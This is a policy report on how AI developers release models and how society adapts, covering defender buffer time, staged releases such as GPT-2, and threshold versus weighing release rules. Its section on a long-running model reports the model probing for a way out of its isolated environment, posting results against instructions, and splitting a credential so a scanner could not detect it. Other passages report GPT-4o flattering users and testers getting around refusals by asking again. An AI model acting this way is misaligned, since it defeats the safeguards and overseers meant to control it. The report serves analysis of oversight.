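| Developer warns them two months later | 2 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Developer keeps the model and the news secret | 4 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Developer publishes the weights at once | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
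| Defenders act on a forecast three months early | −3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Attackers get the capability in month 4, when the follower arrives, even if the first developer holds its model back for longer. The developer can shorten the buffer by publishing its weights or letting someone steal them. It can lengthen the buffer only by slowing its followers, for example by keeping its methods secret. Holding a model back without warning anyone leaves defenders exposed for as long as publishing it would, though the exposure starts later.

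Toner wants to lengthen the buffer at both ends, by delaying open releases of new capabilities and by forecasting them better. In her view, the buffer can start before any model has the capability, as soon as people can clearly see it coming. In 2025, she thought that point had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens.

A buffer shorter than the repair time still helps, because organisations don't all finish repairs on the same day. If they finish at an even rate over the nine months, four ninths of them are safe when the follower arrives. The average organisation is exposed for about 1.4 months, compared with 4.5 months if the weights had been public from the start, though the slowest are still exposed for five months.

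### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI's four-month estimate is an average for general ability, and estimates for hacking are mostly longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

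CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model at hacking, but a six-month-old one overall. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind at hacking. It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI found the gap in hacking narrowing, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

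The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. These estimates also count from the day a closed model was released, so they leave out any months in which its developer used it privately. That extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them about the model.

But an average lag can mislead anyone who plans around it. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps in hacking skill made in April by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The open model GLM-5.3, which Anthropic says nearly matches Mythos, followed within months.

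Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 suggests how this might happen. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from further training. GLM-5.2 was already public, so another group with enough data and computing power might have made similar gains by training a downloaded copy.

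Cost is hardly an obstacle for attackers using open models. AISI estimated that one long run of a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it was matched against. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, cost $1.19. It sometimes refused to help, but AISI got around this by asking again.

A published security fix can help attackers exploit the flaw it repairs. In a test that Epoch AI reported in October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. A software maker therefore needs to deliver a fix to users almost as soon as it publishes the code, or attackers may be able to exploit the flaw before anyone is protected.

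### Where adaptation is weakest

Some capabilities may help attackers much more than defenders. Pilz and colleagues give the example of protein behavior prediction, where even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. A better model also helps defenders less once capability approaches a ceiling, because attackers can then catch up.

Even if defence is poor at one step, avoidance may still be possible at another. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials regardless of what AI models can do. If such measures are not enough, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict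 the capability itself, and should prepare the means to do so in advance.

It is doubtful that adaptation can deal with a loss of control of AI. Toner has less confidence in it here, because people have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions leave more and more important decisions to AI. One defence they propose is research to make AI systems act as people wish, but this looks more like changing the model than adapting to it. One remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers, which assumes that the agencies still have the power to do so.

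The three-step cycle also depends on society surviving its mistakes well enough to learn from them. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage may be permanent if nobody stops it early. Toner is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

Even when a good defence exists, many organisations can't use it. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute about this between Clem Delangue, who heads the open-model host Hugging Face, and a critic, Papadatos. Delangue says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos calls his claim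 overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is probably right about organisations with skilled engineers, but most hospitals have few of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan count it in favour of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody still has to pay. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million on security and so avoids $3 million of damage from a new hacking tool. Adaptation has succeeded, but the hospital is $1 million poorer than if nobody had built the tool, and it had no say in whether the tool was built. Compensation can be a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that people who lose their jobs to AI could even receive more than they used to earn, but under the paper's definition, adaptation can succeed without compensation. Adaptation can also impose burdens that aren't financial. For example, Pilz and colleagues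 note that protecting people from manipulation by AI may require monitoring their private messages.

### What developers can supply

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity. Encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency teams together reduced the risk of using the internet to a level society could live with, which no single policy or company had done. OpenAI wants national governments to promote something similar for AI, and has since made resilience one of its five principles.

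OpenAI thinks this ecosystem will be essential whether AI develops like earlier technologies or much faster. The comparison with cybersecurity supports this claim better in the first case. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that society coped with internet attacks mainly by becoming more resilient. They add that software makers benefited more than attackers from automatic flaw-finding tools, partly because the makers had better access to their own systems. But they recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops. If AI develops much faster, society may not have time to recover from such a period. OpenAI expects that adapting in the usual way would be difficult in that case, and proposes close cooperation with the governments of several countries.

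The argument for resilience also serves OpenAI's interests, because a company can release more with fewer restrictions if other people do the adapting. In the same statement, OpenAI asks for minimal new regulation of almost all uses of today's models. This self-interest is a reason to check how much OpenAI contributes to adaptation, but it doesn't refute the argument, which Kapoor and Narayanan make independently.

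Developers have information and resources that defenders need and can't easily get elsewhere. They usually learn of a new capability first, so they can warn others and let defenders start work earlier. Giving defenders early access to the model can help them fix weaknesses faster. Developers can also publish data on how people use and misuse their models, and pay for security work at organisations that can't afford it. Releasing models in steps is also meant to give society more time to adapt.

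Only governments can make some of the other changes. They can prosecute attackers, require DNA sellers to screen orders, set security standards for power companies and make agreements with other countries. Pilz and colleagues add that automated defences may need official permission to operate inside sensitive networks. A developer can tell a hospital about a flaw, but it can't require a repair or raise taxes to pay for one.

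Kapoor and Narayanan call company programmes important but insufficient. Their examples are OpenAI's cybersecurity grants and Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected defenders early access. They want schools, hospitals and small businesses to have AI-assisted security testing, and they want rewards for finding flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. They find the American government's efforts underwhelming so far. A president can restrict an AI company with a single order, but resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

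Kapoor and Narayanan accept that brief restrictions can give defenders time, but think they can give a few months at most. If governments don't strengthen defences in that time, Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to resort to harsher controls, which could fail as soon as somebody finds a much cheaper way to train a model.

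## Releasing models in steps so that society can learn

Hospitals and power companies can prepare for a new capability only if somebody knows what it does outside the laboratory. One way to find out is iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. OpenAI regards this as a safety measure as well as a way to share AI's benefits, and argues that if AI progresses continuously, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

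### The case for small steps

OpenAI set out the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added that the first AGI would be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The two statements combine four claims:

- Use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI thinks most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, which makes it very hard to plan without experience.
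- Small steps avoid a sudden shock. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, people have time to adjust.
- Institutions respond to what they can see. Policymakers who have experienced AI's benefits and drawbacks can adapt the economy and put regulation in place.
- Errors are cheaper while models are weak. Society can work out what it wants from AI while the stakes are fairly low, and doesn't have to get everything right in one attempt.

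These claims call for different kinds of release. A few hundred employees may be enough to find a fault that tests missed, but legislators learn nothing from a model that only employees use unless someone tells them what happened.

OpenAI also allows for exceptions. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it added that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

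### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. On familiar topics the model wrote reasonable text about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It first released a small version, keeping back the full model, the training data and the training code, and later released three larger versions.

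| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a technical paper and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | Gave the two larger versions to research partners and published samples of text from all four |
| August | 774 million | Reported early findings and published a legal agreement for sharing models |
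| November | 1.5 billion | Released a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how much human help that took, how soon others would build something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already public. Its partners studied readers' reactions, extremist uses, bias and detection.

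Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later survey, credibility rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model.

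Detecting GPT-2's writing was harder. OpenAI's detection program caught about 95% of the full model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 had written 1% of a million posts, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. More than four in five flagged posts would then be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

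Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is only mildly reassuring, because a developer can't see how people use a model they have downloaded, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat.

It is also hard to tell what finding would have stopped the releases. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's results or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan, but Middlebury's result did not change it. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI went ahead partly to give future developers a complete example of a staged release. The example had some influence on Hugging Face and on a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington,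 which both took a similar approach. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the stages as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. MIT Technology Review wrote that the report found both the stages and the partnerships worth repeating.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In a 2025 post, OpenAI used its 2019 handling of GPT-2 as an example of a mistaken approach. It argued that if AGI arrives in one leap, developers can prepare only by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as it had done with GPT-2. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version of the post that calls this caution "disproportionate", but the wording on OpenAI's website is "outsized".

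Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped write the 2019 announcement. He replied on X that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that no part of the decision assumed a sudden leap to AGI.

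The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by the risk of misuse and did not mention a leap. But it also called the decision an experiment, and hoped to prepare AI researchers for a time when they would need rules about what to publish. So OpenAI was partly practising for the future, as it said in 2025, though it could do so without expecting a leap. But Brundage may make the plan sound more settled than it was. In February OpenAI did not promise to release any larger version, and it began to speak of "staged release" only in May.

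Brundage worried mainly about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was treating concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems." The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that OpenAI's view in 2025 also suited its business.

The caution over GPT-2 may have been justified even though the model did little harm that anyone noticed. Suppose a release has a 5% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and a delay that would prevent this causes 2 units. The delay is worthwhile because it avoids an expected 5 units of harm, but 95% of the time it will look unnecessary. thezvi makes the same point without numbers, and adds that iterative deployment is useful only if the developer uses it to work out when to stop.

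The digital rights group EFF made a better criticism of OpenAI in 2019. It objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing up the hints, whether or not withholding the model was right. Outsiders can learn little from a warning they cannot check.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained what had happened in a post-mortem on 2 May.

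OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

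OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The episode supports the claim that use reveals failures, since public complaints exposed within days what OpenAI's tests had missed. It also shows that a small trial can mislead, because people like flattery even when it harms them, and so the fault looked like a success. Expert testers had given OpenAI a better warning before the release, and the company has since promised to let such judgements block a launch even when the metrics are good.

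### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that appeared in a model before any customer had it. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and had announced in May that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. Employees were using it under monitoring when it began to act in ways that no test had covered.

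In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the contest's rules and posted them on GitHub, after spending an hour looking for a way out of its isolated environment. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

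In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two pieces and joined them only when the code ran, so the scanner could not detect the whole credential. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and OpenAI's safeguards mostly checked steps individually.

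OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehaviour, though OpenAI gave no figures. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The missed cases included a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

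This is the best evidence so far that using a model reveals failures that tests miss, but OpenAI found these failures through monitored use by its own staff. The case therefore supports a period of internal or limited deployment, and gives no reason to think general release was necessary. The model also made monitoring somewhat easier by writing openly that it was getting round the scanner, and a model that hid its purpose would be harder to catch.

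### Two economic models of learning

Economists have asked how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back and go on doing damage. Nobody knows in advance whether the disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. When the damage would exceed the technology's output, a sector should switch only if

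this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then occur, *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and *L* is the present value of the loss if it can't.

In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% a year and *η* is one half, so this year's gain must exceed 0.5% of the lasting loss. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to 8.4% and the required gain falls to 0.21% of the loss. Sectors that would do little damage switch to the new technology first, followed by more dangerous ones. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

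If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. When the potential damage is large, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

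Adoption takes decades in the example largely because of the assumption that a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. If the average were two years, full adoption under the same rule would take only about 12 years. The general result, that adoption should be gradual when damage is uncertain and hard to reverse, is much more reliable than the dates.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman let society learn at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Gans calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which only use reveals the harm. In his model, if AI is harmful and a share *x* of the economy adopts it, society discovers the harm with probability *x*. After a period with no sign of harm, a prior probability *μ* falls to

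*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*]

To take invented numbers, suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. There are two periods, the second counts for 90% as much as the first, and a laboratory would find an existing harm 80% of the time. Gans's payoffs then give these shares of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period. (Two formulas printed in his draft don't follow from those payoffs, so the table uses the payoffs themselves.)

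| How society learns about harm | 25% chance of harm, reversible | 25%, irreversible | 35%, reversible | 35%, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only through use | 100% | 78% | 100% | 46% |

At a 35% chance of harm, adoption loses 0.05 on average in the first period. If society can reverse adoption, learning whether to continue is worth 0.585, which outweighs the loss, so everyone should adopt at once. If society can't reverse it, less than half the economy should adopt, though this is still more than if nobody could learn anything.

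The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether society has to use AI to discover its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but accept that early adoption might help. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as drugs, but less well when AI changes how people behave. For example, AI that can write essays might discourage students, but over the years it might also give them new ways to learn.

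Gans's case for speed also depends on discovery rising in proportion to use, which isn't true of many failures. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000. Thirty million conversations would make discovery almost certain, but the fault would also appear about 3,000 times. A small trial is enough for such faults, as it was for OpenAI's long-running model. Mass use reveals more about effects on elections, jobs or schools, which may not exist until millions of people have the technology. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends small experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

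### What a release must be like for anyone to learn from it

A quiet period after a release is reassuring only if people would probably have noticed any harm. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A quiet release lowers that chance to about 2% if use would reveal the danger nine times in ten, but only to about 18% if use would reveal it one time in ten. A slow loss of skill among students, or a model that behaves well while it has little power, could easily be that hard to detect.

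The developer must also be able to undo the release. thezvi argues that a developer can move faster when it keeps control of the model. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it could never have recalled GPT-2. It partly made up for this by releasing GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger versions, so that each irreversible step was fairly small. Even an ordinary leak can be permanent. OpenAI quickly withdrew what its long-running model had posted on GitHub, but contestants had already seen the new training method, and six later record entries cite it. This did no harm, but a working cyberattack would have spread as easily.

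Society also has to learn from each release before the next one. GPT-2's stages were roughly three months apart, but according to Solaiman, substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. If a study takes a year and a developer releases a new model every three months, the results describe a model four releases old. The problem may get worse, since OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly.

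A small step in capability can also have large effects. Suppose an attack on a hospital needs 50 steps in a row to succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step, the success rate is about 8%, and at 99% it is about 60%. Someone watching only the first two models would learn little about the third. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and changes are minor. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's future systems would be that small.

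Weak models' errors can also do significant harm, because the harm depends partly on how many people use the model. GPT-4o was far less capable than the long-running model, but its failure reached ordinary users, some of whom were asking for personal advice, while employees were the first to encounter the long-running model's failures.

Institutions may need to see a capability before they respond to it, but they can see it without having general access. In 2019 OpenAI testified to Congress about AI-generated media before it had released the full GPT-2. A demonstration can start a public debate and give lawmakers something to ask about. But lawmakers can't learn from it how millions of people will use the model, and, as EFF complained, they may have to take the developer's word for the danger.

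### Who learns and who bears the risk

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI's risks to humanity, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could do it. His claim about other industries is too strong, because websites routinely test changes on their users. But people who join a drug trial agree to the risk first, and an independent board can often stop the trial. Most people who used the flattering version of GPT-4o had opened ChatGPT without first agreeing to such a risk.

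After that episode OpenAI planned to let willing users try some updates before everyone else. This would help with consent from users, but a release can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who receives a phishing email written by a chatbot may not even know that a chatbot was involved. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early. A developer is in a similar position when it keeps the revenue and most of the lessons from a release while others suffer some of the harm. One remedy in the paper is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors choose freely.

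*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access to a model, so that testers who publish unflattering results don't have to fear losing that access.

The lessons a developer learns may also do little to help society adapt. OpenAI changed its launch checks after the GPT-4o update and built a new monitor after the failures of its long-running model. Both changes protect people only from OpenAI's models. Outsiders heard about the long-running model's failures only after OpenAI had fixed what it could and restored access, though other developers can still use OpenAI's account of them to check their own monitors.

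OpenAI also helped outsiders learn about GPT-2 by publishing about 250,000 samples of text from each version and giving researchers the full model months before releasing it to the public. The most practical result for institutions outside AI research was a program for detecting machine-written text, which OpenAI considered too inaccurate to use alone.

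## How a release decision weighs benefits against harms

A developer that releases its models in steps must decide before each step whether to proceed. It could follow a threshold rule, which forbids release until the safeguards meet a set standard, however useful the model would be. Or it could follow a weighing rule and choose the option with the best balance of expected benefits and harms.

Two models might be equally helpful to someone building a biological weapon, but one could greatly speed up the search for new antibiotics while the other mostly writes advertisements. A threshold rule treats them alike, but a weighing rule might allow the antibiotic model and forbid the other. This flexibility makes weighing attractive, but it relies on a company to estimate honestly how much good its own product will do.

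### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a model would bring 100 units of benefit a month, and its developer is comparing release options over the next twelve months. Releasing the model now would carry a 2% chance of one serious misuse. Waiting three months to improve the safeguards would lower that chance to 0.5%. Letting selected partners use the model during those three months would bring 30% of the benefit for that period, with a 0.6% chance of misuse overall. Each total in the table is the benefit minus the expected harm, which is the chance of misuse times the harm it would cause. All the numbers are invented.

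| Option | Benefit over 12 months | Chance of serious misuse | Total if the harm is 10,000 | Total if the harm is 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1,200 | 2% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wait three months | 900 | 0.5% | 850 | 650 |
| Partners first, then everyone | 990 | 0.6% | 930 | 690 |

The developer should release at once if the harm would be below 15,000 units, start with partners if it would be between 15,000 and 90,000, and choose a full wait if it would be between 90,000 and 180,000. At 50,000, releasing at once is the worst of these three options. Above 180,000, the developer does best not to release the model that year.

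So the ranking depends on the size of the worst harm, which the developer knows least about. It can count its customers, estimate what they gain, and pay people to attack its safeguards to see how often they succeed. But nobody has seen an AI-assisted pandemic, and careful experts could easily differ by a factor of ten on how much harm one would do. In this example, raising the estimate from 10,000 to 100,000 changes the best choice from immediate release to a full wait.

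A threshold rule lets a developer decide without estimating the size of the harm. Suppose the developer forbids itself any release with more than a 1% chance of serious misuse, and so releases to partners first. Compared with releasing at once, the expected net benefit is 70 units lower if the harm would have been 10,000 and 490 units higher if it would have been 50,000. But someone still has to choose the limit. A limit of 0.55% would also forbid releasing to partners first, giving up 90 units of benefit to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on the size of the harm.

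### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the clearest threshold rule among the leading companies' policies. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical one if it creates a new kind of threat. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well.

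The decision goes through several steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, judges from the results whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests.
3. If the model has reached one, staff report on how severe harm could come about, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
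4. The group recommends release, further testing, or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board can reverse it.

In judging the safeguards, the group considers the model's capability, the ways it could cause severe harm, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other developers' models already pose. Benefits are not on the list, but they can still influence the outcome. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which gives some weight to the downsides of delay. The chief executive may accept whatever risk remains, and may decide without the group. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the reasoning doesn't have to include an estimate of the benefits. Because the chief executive has this much discretion, a threshold rule can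 become an unwritten weighing of benefits against harms.

The standard is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the sections on safeguards mostly don't say how sure OpenAI must be that they work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI promises to set a target for how effective each safeguard must be, but it chooses the targets itself for each release. One group of executives could take "sufficiently minimize" to allow a 1% chance of disaster, and another only 0.1%.

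OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a lower threshold for harm. Written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, and says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework has no matching estimate of what people would gain from the model.

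Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the older framework. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. But when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached that level for hacking, *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. That version requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, so the company had to work out the standard for those safeguards at about the time it needed to apply it.

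Since then OpenAI has moved its checks to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it is released to the public.

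OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead. This overhead would count against the monitoring under a weighing rule, but under a threshold rule OpenAI has to accept it unless it can meet the standard with less computing power.

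### Anthropic's weighing and Google DeepMind's safety cases

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be a threshold rule. The version in force since July 2026 still has a table of thresholds, but most of the strict requirements in it are now recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic mostly describes its own decisions in terms of weighing benefits against costs. It says the policy is how it aims to make sure that its models' benefits exceed their costs, "from the perspective of the world at large". Its Risk Reports are to explain whether it believes the risks of training or deploying its models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". This changes the rule as well as the tone, and it follows from dropping the promise to pause. If a company may go ahead while the risk is above the level it would recommend for everyone, it needs some other reason to do so,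 and the benefits provide one.

Weighing benefits against harms takes numbers, or something that works like numbers, and Anthropic states the aim without naming a unit for benefits to the world. Much of its reasoning about harm is verbal too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment which the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The chance of unmitigated harm is 0.8% if those phrases mean 2% and 60%, and 2.5% if they mean 5% and 50%. Both readings are fair, but with a harm of 50,000 units, they differ by 850 units of expected harm, which is more than any option in the example was worth at that level of harm.

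Internal reviewers send their comments on a Risk Report to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who give final approval, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are supposed to keep the company to its public purpose. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The same month, Anthropic made explicit that it can pause development whenever it thinks fit, even when the policy doesn't require it. Any company can do this, but it means Anthropic can decide not to proceed after weighing the benefits and harms.

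Even a rule with thresholds needs someone to judge whether a model has reached one. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. If a normal year multiplies the effective computation behind AI by nine, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. Anthropic has to compare the current pace with the fastest it ever saw over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so people could easily disagree about whether progress has doubled in speed.

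In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing in which the company said it had based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other about the company. They could still lead to different decisions. A company that acts on its forecast tightens its safeguards before the dangerous model exists, while one that waits for a particular model to meet the threshold may have very little time to tighten them.

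Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) is closer to OpenAI's. It sets Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches a level that concerns misuse, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, and the company makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that strong safeguards can slow innovation and restrict access, and it wants to strike a balance. Benefits therefore matter in principle, but the framework doesn't call for estimating them before a particular release.

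All three companies assess harms more systematically than benefits. This makes some sense, because most customers will notice a useful product without a report, while a possible catastrophe is easy to miss unless someone looks for it. But a company that claims the benefits justify the risks should be able to estimate the size of both.

### Marginal risk and a rival's release

How much harm a release does also depends on what people can already do without it. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, centres on this marginal risk, which it defines as the added risk to society from deliberate misuse of an open-weight model, beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already allow. If a model's instructions for culturing a dangerous bacterium are no better than those in a library book, the marginal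 risk is small even though the answer is alarming.

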